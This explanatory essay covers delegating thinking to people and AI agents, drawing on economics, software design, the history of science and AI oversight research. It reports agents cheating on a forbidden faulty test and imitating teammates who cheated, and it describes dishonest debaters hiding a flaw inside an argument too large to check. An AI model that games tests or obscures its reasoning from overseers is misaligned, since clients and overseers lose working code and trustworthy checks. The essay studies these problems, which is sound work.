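Separate sources can stop being independent once they start working together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code just to pass that test. Working alone, 7% did so anyway. Of the agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

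Suppose three agents submit work one after another, each able to see what came before, and the client goes with the majority. If each cheated independently 7% of the time, at least two would cheat in about 1.4% of cases. At the rates Vaid found, assuming the system accepts every cheat, this would happen in about 10% of cases, making the vote less trustworthy than a single agent.

Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating with warnings and 30% without them.

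Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. A client who has measured an agent's reliability in one setting may therefore need to measure it again after changing the instructions or adding other agents.

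### Right once or right every time

An average success rate also doesn't show whether a supplier fails at random or always on the same tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and ran each question six times to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each.

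The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got all 16 answers in a group right 86% of the time on average. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% on single tries to 92.4% on groups, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63%.

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their failures were concentrated on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every run, and the other half from questions it got right on only some runs. Asking again can help only with the second group. Concentrated failures are worse for voting but better for long chains, since a chain that avoids the difficult questions may contain no errors. They also give clients a chance to learn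 which tasks to do themselves.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often these models fail in everyday use. People also made mistakes, answering 91% of their questions correctly on a single try, even though the researchers had removed those that more than one of four people missed.

People and models did badly on different tasks. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Some of the models' worst results were in counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. This suggests that a person and a model may catch more of each other's mistakes than two models would.

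### Do people rely on tools as much as they should?

A client needs at least a rough idea of a tool's reliability to decide whether to use it, and people do not seem good at judging this for chatbots. PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* describes experiments in which people worked on puzzles with a chatbot's help. They often submitted wrong answers because the chatbot had confidently given them bad advice. Many still did when the researchers offered money for correct answers.

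Someone who cannot tell a source's good advice from its bad may do best to accept all of it, mistakes included, if the source is right more often than they are, as a patient might with a doctor. The bonuses make laziness a less likely explanation, but they give people no reason to overrule a tool they think is better than they are. However, people who enjoy careful thinking, or who are good at solving unfamiliar problems, rejected more of the bad advice, so it was possible to spot at least some of the errors. A more direct way to test whether people rely less on less reliable tools would be to give them tools of different quality.

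People may also misjudge how well they are doing with a tool's help. A WBUR opinion piece (2026) describes a study in which people who used AI became worse at assessing their own performance. Most trusted the AI, often without asking a follow-up question. Such a question is often the easiest check available, and even an imperfect check can greatly reduce how reliable a client needs the source to be.

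The results of *Humanity's First Exam* point to another source of error. A language model may solve a hard logic problem but fail to count mugs. People expect anyone who can do the first to be able to do the second, so a user who has seen a model do difficult work may trust it most where it is weakest. The models' expressions of doubt may not help much. Among the questions they got wrong, Anthropic's models hedged on 39%, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not measure hedging in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether a hedge is a sign of error.

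In *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, Gu (2026) proposes showing people how a tool performs on the kind of task they have in mind. The system sorts requests into 30 types and uses people's votes between pairs of models to show which model tends to win on each type. If voters often declare a tie on a type of task, the system treats this as a warning and may ask the user a question or have a second model check the work. These specific cues should be more useful than a single overall score. But a model can win votes without being right, a tie may only mean that both answers were good, and a second model may share the first one's mistakes. Gu has not yet tested whether the cues lead people to rely on the models more sensibly.

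## How can thinking be divided among minds that do not share their work?

Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program. People usually divide a large job instead, giving each person a different part, and nobody sees all of it, as in Hardwig's physics team. How well this works depends on where they divide the job, because that determines what the people working on different parts have to tell each other.

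### Two ways to split one program

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of splitting a program that makes an index for finding titles by any of their words. The program takes a line such as "Pride and Prejudice" and repeatedly moves the first word to the end, which gives "and Prejudice Pride" and "Prejudice Pride and". It then prints every version of every line in alphabetical order.

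The first split follows the steps of the work. One part, or module, reads the lines, three others shift, sort and print them, and a fifth runs these four in order. The modules share tables in the computer's memory, so everyone who writes a module must know how the tables are laid out.

In the second split, each module keeps a design decision to itself, a principle called *information hiding*. For example, only a storage module knows how the lines are stored. The other modules ask it for what they need through commands such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r. Parnas listed five decisions that programmers might later want to change, and traced which modules each change would affect:

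| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the first split (of 5) | Modules affected in the second split (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all the lines in main memory | 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | 5 | 1 |
| Recording where each shifted line starts, instead of storing it in full | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting the whole list before printing begins | at least 2 | 1 |

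The computer might run exactly the same instructions under both splits, but the splits differ in what the programmers have to know and how soon they can start working separately. The second split can slow the program because its modules keep calling one another, unless a special tool merges them when it assembles the program.

The count makes the second split look somewhat better than it is, because its modules were designed to hide exactly this kind of decision. If the programmers wanted to print a page number beside each title, they would have to change the input module to read the number, the storage module to keep it and the output module to print it. Information hiding therefore works best when people correctly predict what will change.

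Parnas also found that he had revealed too much, which he called a design error. He had specified that his shifting module would supply the shifted lines in a particular order, though no other module needed that order. This ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start and so made a separate sorting step unnecessary. A supplier has to keep every guarantee that clients might rely on, as Python's developers have to keep their sort stable.

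So the interface has to say what a module does, which requests it accepts and what happens when a request breaks the rules.

### When a summary is enough

Hiding a part's inner workings is safe only if they have little effect on the other parts. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system *nearly decomposable* if each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run.

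His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies throughout the building. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has nearly the same temperature. Once each room has settled, predicting what happens next takes only one thermometer per room, much as Hayek's buyers of tin need only its price.

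Simon thought this structure was common in nature and in organisations, although most imaginable systems lack it. He explained why with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

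Suppose each watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding any one part. Tempus adds 1,000 parts without interruption in only about 43 of every million attempts. On average, he adds about 2.3 million parts for each watch he finishes, while Hora adds fewer than 1,200, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000. He concluded that complex things made of stable parts are common because they are the ones that have had time to form.

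### Working together without agreeing on what the words mean

The programmers who wrote the index at least agreed on what a character was. People from different fields may not even agree on basic terms. The historian of science Peter Galison calls the places where they cooperate anyway *trading zones*. In *Trading with the Enemy*, he imagines one person swapping a salt shaker for another's statuette. The statuette may be a religious object to one and an ornament to the other, but they only have to agree on the swap.

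Physicists in the early twentieth century traded in this way over the mass of the electron. As Galison recounts in *Trading Zone*, Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham thought this mass came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, while Albert Einstein started from a new account of space and time. All three agreed that experimenters could test their theories by bending the paths of fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields. When one set of results contradicted Lorentz's hypothesis, he wrote that he had to abandon it. Einstein doubted that the experimenter had done the work properly, but he accepted that the experiment was relevant.

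From late 1940, physicists and engineers developed radar at a wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where they had to build a shared language. The physicists' equations were too complicated to solve for real equipment, and the engineers' usual methods failed because microwaves are about as long as ordinary electrical components, which makes the components leak energy.

But the engineers could treat a complicated device, such as a loudspeaker, as a simple circuit that behaved the same way from the outside. The physicist Julian Schwinger and his co-workers used the physicists' equations to work out such "equivalent circuits" for the hollow pipes and cavities in a radar set. Engineers could then calculate with familiar algebra. Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, describes the result as a pidgin that took its vocabulary mostly from the physicists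 and its grammar from the engineers.

An equivalent circuit hides information much as the storage module does, because it gives engineers the cavity's effect on the rest of the set and leaves out the fields inside. After the war, the physicist Schwinger used the same approach in the quantum theory of the electron. He put the details he could not calculate into a few parameters and kept what experiments could measure.

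This narrow interface took a lot of work to build. Physicists and engineers had to sit in the same rooms because, as one physicist explained, seminars rarely went into enough detail and written reports were either too detailed or "simply unread". The pidgin they developed lasted longer than Benson-Tilsen's description of pidgins as improvised and short-lived would suggest, and by the end of the war it had become a field of its own, microwave physics.

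### Passing hard problems up

People who divide up a job must decide who does what. To send each problem to an employee who can solve it, a company must first work out what kind of problem it is and who knows about it. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, shows that a hierarchy is a natural solution when this matching is difficult. Ordinary workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists.

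Suppose each worker gets one problem a day and can solve 80% of them. An expert can solve the others, and each referral takes a quarter of her day. A worker then uses 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 of the expert's day on average, so one expert can serve

1 ÷ (0.25 × 0.2) = 20 workers.

Together these 21 people solve 20 problems a day. Without an expert, 21 workers would solve about 17. If all 21 were experts, they would solve 21, but 20 more people would have to learn things that each of them needs only one day in five.

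If better communication halves the time a referral takes, the expert can serve 40 workers, or 20 who solve only 60% of their problems themselves. Faster communication can therefore reduce how much workers need to know.

Nobody in this arrangement needs to know in advance who can solve what, because workers try each problem and pass it on if they get stuck. But this works only if they notice that they have failed. A nurse who mistakes a rare disease for a common one will not refer the patient. If workers notice only half of their failures, 10% of all problems end with a wrong answer that the expert never sees. She also gets half as many referrals and could serve 40 workers, so the organisation looks more efficient even though more of its answers are wrong.

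Workers may also notice a problem and keep quiet. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *authority gradient* from aviation, where large differences in rank and experience can hinder communication. Junior staff may not voice concerns, and senior staff may give incomplete instructions because they assume everyone knows the rest. They argue that the same could happen among AI agents if an agent's tendency to please makes it reluctant to challenge a request.

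According to Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies*, economists have used such models to study wage inequality, the growth of firms and international trade. The early evidence was limited but supported the view that it matters how firms organise knowledge.

### Why not everyone should use the best method

A hierarchy divides problems by difficulty, but people working on the same unsolved problem must choose between methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance. Being rational, they all choose X-rays, and the problem remains unsolved.

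Adding people to a method usually helps less and less. In one version of Kitcher's model, n people who use a method succeed with probability

p × (1 − e^(−kn)).

Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly its chance of success rises as more people work on it. Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models. To keep the sums simple, Kitcher assumes that at most one method will succeed.

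| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 52% |
| 13 | 7 | 59% |
| 0 | 20 | 26% |

The twentieth chemist to use X-rays adds only 0.9 percentage points to the community's chance of success. The first to build models would add 2.9 points, although model building is only half as promising. If there were only six chemists, all of them should use X-rays, because each would add more that way than by building models.

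A community should also avoid splitting up if a method needs a large team to make much progress. In another version of the model, progress is slow until enough people have joined, so two half-sized teams can do worse than one full-sized team.

Kitcher concludes that what is rational for each scientist can be bad for the community. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks it was better for geology that somebody did, even if the evidence was against the theory. A scientist could do this without deceiving herself if she accepted that the theory was probably false and worked on it because her colleagues were already working on the more likely one.

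The model makes the choice look easier than it is, because real scientists do not know the values of p and k. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised it, and Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches and learn how good each one is by trying it. The model also assumes that everyone will recognise the right structure when somebody finds it. If they could not, seven chemists with a wrong structure might mislead the other thirteen.

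### How far can people cut up a hard problem?

Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can solve them one at a time in about 500 attempts. Ten thieves could also take one dial each and work without communicating. The work can be divided because each click shows that one part is right before anyone has solved the rest.

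With many hard problems, there is no obvious sign when part of a solution is right. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that people can still solve such problems by splitting them into small tasks, each for a worker who sees only that task. One worker breaks a question into simpler ones and hands them to others, who may break them up again. Each worker then combines the few answers they get back and passes the result up. If this works, people could use it to judge an AI system's reasoning even when it is too long for any one of them to follow.

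Ought, a non-profit research group, tested the idea on people. In an experiment it reported in 2020, participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. This exposed some bad arguments, since an argument for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps. Perhaps some participants needed the missing context to understand a step.

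In the same year, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which careful workers could not solve either. They were studying debates in which one side splits its argument into parts, the other side picks the part it thinks is wrong, and the two then argue only about that part, so the judge never has to follow the whole argument. But a dishonest debater can build an argument so large that the opponent cannot find the mistake in it, even when they know there is one.

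Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. The opponent can quickly test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. The debater then splits the claim into two, saying that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but the opponent does not know which. If she challenges the true one, she loses. Even if she guesses right, she faces the same choice about a thousand more times.

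In this case the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but many subjects have no such test. Tomašev and colleagues' earlier suggestion, to keep splitting a task until someone can check each part, does not help either, because although anyone can check whether one number divides another, there are far too many numbers to check.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*. The prover splits the claim into parts, and the estimator only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and argues that the estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator could give each small range of numbers a tiny chance of containing a factor. Together these chances are enough to reject the claim, but the prover cannot show that any one of them is wrong, because it does not know where the factor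 is either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses, provided that small changes in the estimates would not overturn the conclusion. A true claim may therefore still lose if the only argument for it is long and sensitive to such changes.

### What to send along with a task

People who delegate tasks to AI agents have to decide where to cut and what to pass on. Of the task features that Tomašev and colleagues list, three matter most here:

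- **Verifiability** is how easily the client can check the result. Open-ended research is hard to check, so it needs a trusted supplier or expensive supervision.
- **Reversibility** is whether anyone can undo the effects. An agent that sends emails needs stricter limits than one that only drafts them.
- **Context** is how much background the task requires, and how sensitive it is. A task that needs little background can go to a less trusted supplier without exposing private information.

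These features also suggest where to divide a job. Suppose someone wants an AI agent to arrange a trip. Finding flights takes little private information, the traveller can check the result, and a mistake does no harm until somebody pays. Buying the ticket requires a card number and may be impossible to undo. It therefore makes sense to separate the two tasks, even if one agent could easily do both. Each division adds work, because somebody has to write the instructions and check the results, and for small, routine tasks this can outweigh the benefit. Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but do not test it.

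They also worry about long chains of delegation. People carry out many orders without thinking about them, as long as nothing seems clearly wrong. If every agent in a chain does this, a small misunderstanding at the top can reach the bottom unquestioned. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous, but an agent can judge whether it is ambiguous much better if it knows what the request is for.

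Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that orders should come with reasons, because an agent that knows only the order cannot tell which departures from it would serve the order's purpose. When he had AI agents build a mobile app, he told them that the text was too small because people had to be able to read the screen in about a second. The agents could apply that reason to later choices, which they could not have done with an order to enlarge the text. He also cites a review of 23 experiments in which giving people a reason for a request improved their engagement and performance by a small to moderate amount, but slightly lowered their confidence in their own competence.

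The agent also has to give the client reasons for what it did. An agent might report that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file "by keeping the newer version". The client learns more if the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists, which somebody can check. But a reason can persuade people without informing them. In a 2021 study that Lumbroso cites, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

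He proposes that every important choice be recorded with a condition that would have reversed it, stated so that a third party can test it. In his example, a team recommends one way of keeping users logged in to an app, but would recommend another if a security review required the team to be able to cut off a user at the next request. To test the record, someone who took no part in the decision reads it and predicts what the agent would choose if the circumstances changed. The same AI model then makes the choice again, with and without the change, and without seeing the record. If its choices do not match the prediction, the stated reason may not have been the real one, though the model may also have lacked some context or behaved inconsistently.

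This is compatible with information hiding, Parnas's principle that modules should reveal as little as possible. His modules had precise specifications, so their users did not need reasons. But a client who cannot specify everything in advance needs another way to guide an agent through unforeseen cases, and a reason can do that without revealing the details of the work. A client who knows what would reverse a choice also knows which news to pass on, such as the result of the security review.

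Lumbroso has not yet run his test, and his evidence so far comes mainly from his own projects. Stating a real condition for reversing a choice also seems harder than it sounds. When he checked ten conditions that he and his AI collaborators had written during actual work, all ten described how hard it would be to reverse the choice instead of what would justify reversing it.

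## What if the supplier has aims of its own?

A supplier's reasons and warnings help a client only if the supplier wants the client to have the truth. A financial adviser who earns a commission on every pound invested may know exactly how much of a client's savings should go into a fund, and still want the client to invest more. Goldman's novice could only treat such an interest as a reason for doubt, but a client who knows the size of the bias can work out how useful the advice is and whether it would be better to let the adviser decide.

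Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot check, which economists call *cheap talk*. They showed that a biased expert will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, applies a simple version of their model to financial advisers:

- The right share of the client's savings to invest, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The adviser knows x and the client does not.
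- If the client invests a share a, her loss is (a − x)².
- The adviser's loss is (a − x − b)², where b is his bias. He would like her to invest x + b.

Suppose b is 0.1. The adviser cannot credibly report x itself. If the client believed every figure, the adviser would say 0.4 when x was 0.3. If she subtracted 0.1 from each figure, he would say 0.5.

But he can credibly say "low" or "high" if "low" means that x is below 0.3 and "high" means that it is above. The client then invests the middle of the range, which is 0.15 when she hears "low" and 0.65 when she hears "high". If x is 0.2, the adviser wants her to invest 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he tells the truth. If x is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he has no preference. A split at 0.5 would not work, because the client would invest 0.25 or 0.75, and an adviser who knew that x was 0.45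 would say "high", since the 0.55 he wants is closer to 0.75.

Three messages are impossible. The adviser has no preference at each boundary only if every range is 4b, or 0.4, wider than the one below it, and three ranges would then need more than 1.2 in total. With two messages, the client's expected loss is 0.031. Without any advice, she would invest half her savings, and her expected loss would be 0.083.

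### Giving the decision away

If the client lets the adviser invest for her, he chooses x + 0.1 every time and she loses 0.1², or 0.01. This is a third of what she loses when she takes his advice but decides for herself. When she keeps the decision, she cannot promise not to correct for his bias, so he has to be vague. Giving him the decision commits her not to correct for it. She accepts a small error every time, but he uses everything he knows.

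Her expected losses for other biases are as follows. In the last column she lets the adviser invest any share up to 1 − b:

| Adviser's bias | Credible messages | Takes advice and decides | Lets the adviser decide | Lets the adviser decide, up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
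| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.35 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.065 |

In this model, delegating is the client's best choice whenever the adviser can say anything credible, which requires a bias below 0.25. Letting him decide is still better than guessing until the bias exceeds about 0.289, after which she should ignore him and invest half.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reaches a similar conclusion under more general assumptions. Clients should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to their own uncertainty. A client who knew x to within a range of 0.3 would lose only 0.0075 by choosing the midpoint, so she should not delegate even to an adviser with a bias of 0.1. The case for delegating therefore weakens as the client learns more.

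A cap helps because the adviser reaches it only when x is high. With a bias of 0.1, he reaches the cap of 0.9 when x is above 0.8, and 0.9 is what the client would choose if she knew only that x was above 0.8. But she has to know his bias to set the cap correctly.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the client worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, presumably because an agent who fears a refusal proposes what the client will accept instead of what he knows to be best. But Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argues that this result fails in another reasonable model.

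### Clients who take advice literally

All this assumes that the client sees through the adviser. Ottaviani also considers a case in which some clients are naive and invest whatever figure the adviser names, but he cannot tell which clients these are. If half of them are naive, he names x + 0.2. The naive clients invest that much, which is 0.1 more than he would like. The others subtract 0.2 and invest exactly x, which is 0.1 less than he would like. He would gain nothing overall by naming a higher or lower figure.

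The sophisticated clients now lose nothing, and the naive ones lose 0.04. If three-quarters of his clients were sophisticated, he would exaggerate by 0.4 and the naive ones would lose 0.16, about twice what they would lose by ignoring him. So a client who follows advice exactly can lose more because other clients have learned to discount it.

A biased supplier can still be truthful about some things. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take one and does not care which. The buyer learns nothing from the seller's praise for both, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds, and both sides gain. A client who suspects a surgeon of favouring surgery may therefore learn more by asking which of two operations is better than by asking whether to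 have one.

A second supplier can also help if the client has a possible response that both suppliers would hate, such as walking away. The client can respond that way whenever their reports differ, so neither supplier gains by lying alone. Wolitzky describes the assumption that such a response exists as unrealistic but instructive. The method also fails if the suppliers agree on a lie beforehand.

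### Deciding in name only

The adviser's client could choose any share from 0 to 1, but many clients can only say yes or no. Suppose an operation's benefit to a patient is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the surgeon's fee makes the operation worth 0.2 more to her than to him. She recommends it whenever his benefit is above −0.2. His average benefit is 0.4 when she recommends it and −0.6 when she doesn't, so he should follow her advice in both cases. He therefore always does what she would have chosen for him, even though he keeps the right to decide.

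Similarly, Aybas and Callander (2024) find in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* that when there are many possible actions and much is unknown, advice can lead to exactly what the expert would choose with full authority. An investor who hears "0.6" from an adviser with a known bias can adjust the number to correct for it. A patient whose doctor picks one drug out of thousands has no such way to correct the advice, even if he is sure that the doctor has a favourite manufacturer.

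*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In its model, a client and a supplier both investigate a set of projects that look alike at first, though some would be disastrous. If the client learns what the projects are worth, the client picks the best one. Otherwise, the client approves whatever the supplier proposes, because the supplier's favourite is likely to be of some use and a random choice could be a disaster.

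Suppose the client learns the facts 20% of the time and the supplier 80% of the time. The client's choice prevails in 20% of cases and the supplier's in 80% × 80% = 64%. In the other 16%, neither knows the facts and nothing happens. The client has all the formal authority, but the supplier makes most of the decisions. Overwork and urgency both increase the supplier's share. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to pass the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished.

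A client can respond by investigating more, but this takes time and gives the supplier less reason to look for good projects, because he expects to be overruled. Suppose the supplier's favourite project is worth 90% as much to the client as the client's own favourite, and that each percentage point added to the client's chance of learning the facts takes one off the supplier's. If the client never investigates, the supplier always learns the facts and the client gets 90% of the best possible value. If the client learns the facts half the time, he gets 50% + 50% × 50% × 90% = 72.5%, assuming he gets nothing when neither of them learns the facts. This invented example shows how supervision can leave the client worse off when the supplier's aims are close to his own. If their aims are further apart, the supplier may also withhold information that would help the client investigate.

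Aghion and Tirole therefore suggest that clients keep the decisions they know most about and give away those that matter little to them but a great deal to the supplier. They also say that formal authority remains useful to an ignorant client when the supplier can prove that a project is not one of the harmful ones, because the client can refuse to approve any project without such a certificate.

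Counting refusals does not show who has real authority. The essay *Rubber stamp errors* points out that a client who never refuses may be powerless, or may be so powerful that nobody dares to propose anything she would reject. A powerful client might start refusing good proposals just to prove her independence, while a powerless one might delegate carelessly because she thinks her signature still protects her. Her real authority depends on whether she would notice a bad proposal, and a client who does not share the supplier's understanding often would not.

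### When new understanding brings new aims

In these economic models, the client knows what she wants, and advice changes only her beliefs. Benson-Tilsen (2022) worries that understanding also affects what a mind pursues. His concern applies to any mind in which one part has understanding that the other parts do not share, so the supplier may be part of the client.

The part of a mind that understands something exerts some control over the other parts through its predictions, explanations, plans and recommendations, and by directing their attention. The other parts cannot verify that this control is neutral. Even a doctor whose numbers are all correct has decided what counts as success and which treatments to mention. Her patient cannot correct for these decisions by subtracting a known amount, such as 0.1, because he does not know which answers her judgement has shaped or in which direction.

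A mind that needs a great deal of new understanding therefore faces a dilemma, according to Benson-Tilsen:

- **It can integrate the understanding.** Its values depend on the concepts in which it describes the world. New concepts change which possibilities it can conceive of, so its values may shift.
- **It can keep the understanding outside.** But something has to interpret the understanding and extend it to new situations. That takes an agency, which may have aims that conflict with the mind's own.

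He deliberately uses terms like "values" and "agency" loosely, and the dilemma is better read as a description of two risks than as a proof that one of them must occur.

Integration sometimes forces a choice that the old values do not settle. When the heart and the brain always stopped within minutes of each other, a family might have wanted doctors to do everything possible until a relative died. Ventilators can now keep the heart beating after the brain has died, so the family has to decide which death it meant. Benson-Tilsen says that translating old values into a new language may leave free choices like this. But making such a choice seems closer to working out what one cares about than to losing it, and most learning does not require one. A programmer who learns how Python's sort merges runs still wants the same lists in the same order. Benson-Tilsen also says it is not clear that integrated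 understanding has to change an agent's values, and he suspects that the answer lies in values compatible with growing understanding.

The risk of relying on outside understanding also varies a great deal. A sorting routine does not seem to have aims, and a greatest common divisor with its certificate needs no further interpretation. Benson-Tilsen's argument applies mainly to continuing work on new problems. He reasons that the more new understanding a search program finds, the more likely it is that the program could keep finding more without limit, and that anything able to do this is a mind with agency. This seems the weakest step, since a chess program can find a great deal that no player knew and never learn anything except chess. Conflicting aims can also do little harm. The investor gains by delegating to an adviser with a bias of 0.1, and the theorem against delegating every decision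 to a misaligned supplier does not rule out delegating a few.

His argument is stronger when neither side can predict where the supplier's work will lead. Scientists curious about radioactive materials and hopeful about abundant energy produced understanding that other people used to build weapons, though no adviser had misled anyone. Understanding sought for one purpose is useful for other purposes, so it can strengthen agents whose aims the original client never considered.

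Benson-Tilsen suggests a way to use new understanding without adopting its aims. The agent uses it to generate recommendations, but follows one only when its consequences can be described unambiguously in the agent's old terms. For example, a patient could accept a drug that halves his risk of a stroke and causes mild nausea, but would decline one that was supposed to give him a "better integrated personality", because he could not tell whether he wanted that.

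Like the investor's cap, this rule lets the supplier choose freely within limits that the client understands. But the client gives up any benefit that makes sense only in the new terms. A larger problem is that the supplier writes the description. If the doctor leaves out a side effect, the consequences look clear to the patient when they are not. The rule works best when the client can observe the consequences directly or get the description from somebody else.

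### A parliament that does not understand

In *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), Benson-Tilsen considers what kind of value could survive new understanding. Someone who values parliamentary government wants a parliament to settle questions about budgets and laws, including questions nobody has thought of yet, but does not have to want any particular outcome. He calls this a *process value*, since it concerns how a mind or society should decide.

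If a technology that the parliament cannot understand shifts power elsewhere, the people who control it have no reason to bring anything before the parliament, and their values gradually replace the parliament's. From the inside, the parliament may still seem able to handle anything, because it can debate whatever comes before it.

The case is harder if the new thing is a way of thinking instead of a machine. The parliament could try to suppress it, but would need what Benson-Tilsen calls the "Understanding Police". These officers would have to understand the new way of thinking well enough to recognise it, or decoys and false intentions could hide it from them. So keeping it out would require the understanding that the parliament wanted to avoid. He concludes that a process value lasts only if it is open to new ways of thinking as well as to new artefacts.

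Real parliaments govern technologies that their members don't understand. They can require drug companies to run trials and report how many patients died, a consequence every member understands. They can make banks send payments through accounts that auditors can read, whatever theory lies behind the trades. These measures control what people do with an idea without identifying who believes it. However, they work only while the drugs and payments must pass through channels the parliament controls, and a new way of thinking might reveal a channel that nobody thought to close. The example therefore shows that a parliament needs someone it has good reason to rely on who can tell when its rules no longer reach what they were meant to govern, but not that the parliament must share every new understanding.

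### Making suppliers answerable

Societies have long dealt with biased suppliers by changing what the suppliers stand to gain. Ottaviani's adviser cares about commissions, but also about repeat business and good publicity, which give him a reason to advise well. Regulators can also limit what he receives from the firms whose products he recommends. One British rule book that Ottaviani cites let advisers accept research and price data, but not office equipment, staff salaries or direct payments.

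Legal liability works in a similar way, by making the supplier bear part of the client's loss. If the adviser with a bias of 0.1 also bore a loss equal to his client's, his favourite share would fall from x + 0.1 to x + 0.05. In the table above, halving the bias roughly halves the client's loss when she takes advice and cuts it by three-quarters when she delegates. Licensing adds a minimum standard of training, and a licensed supplier can lose the licence.

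None of these helps much if nobody notices the failure, since clients do not sue over harms they cannot see. Concern for reputation can even distort advice. Ottaviani mentions research suggesting that this may happen to advisers who earn no commissions. For instance, an adviser who wants to look competent might tell clients what they already expect to hear.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that people can delegate to one another largely because of institutions like these, which took centuries to build and do not come with software agents. People can question or punish a colleague who approves a change to a program, and the colleague may have professional and legal duties. An AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless people have arranged for it to. Meetings, sign-offs and audits developed to match the speed at which people work, and AI agents can produce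 far more than these processes can handle. People also say "I don't know", or hedge in ways their colleagues have learned to read, whereas an AI system's expressions of confidence are only loosely related to how reliable it is.

Dykstra does not claim that delegating to people is safe. The contrast with delegating to AI is also weaker than it sounds, because a court can hold the company that makes or uses an AI system liable. But when several companies, models and employees have contributed to one change, it may be unclear who should be held responsible.

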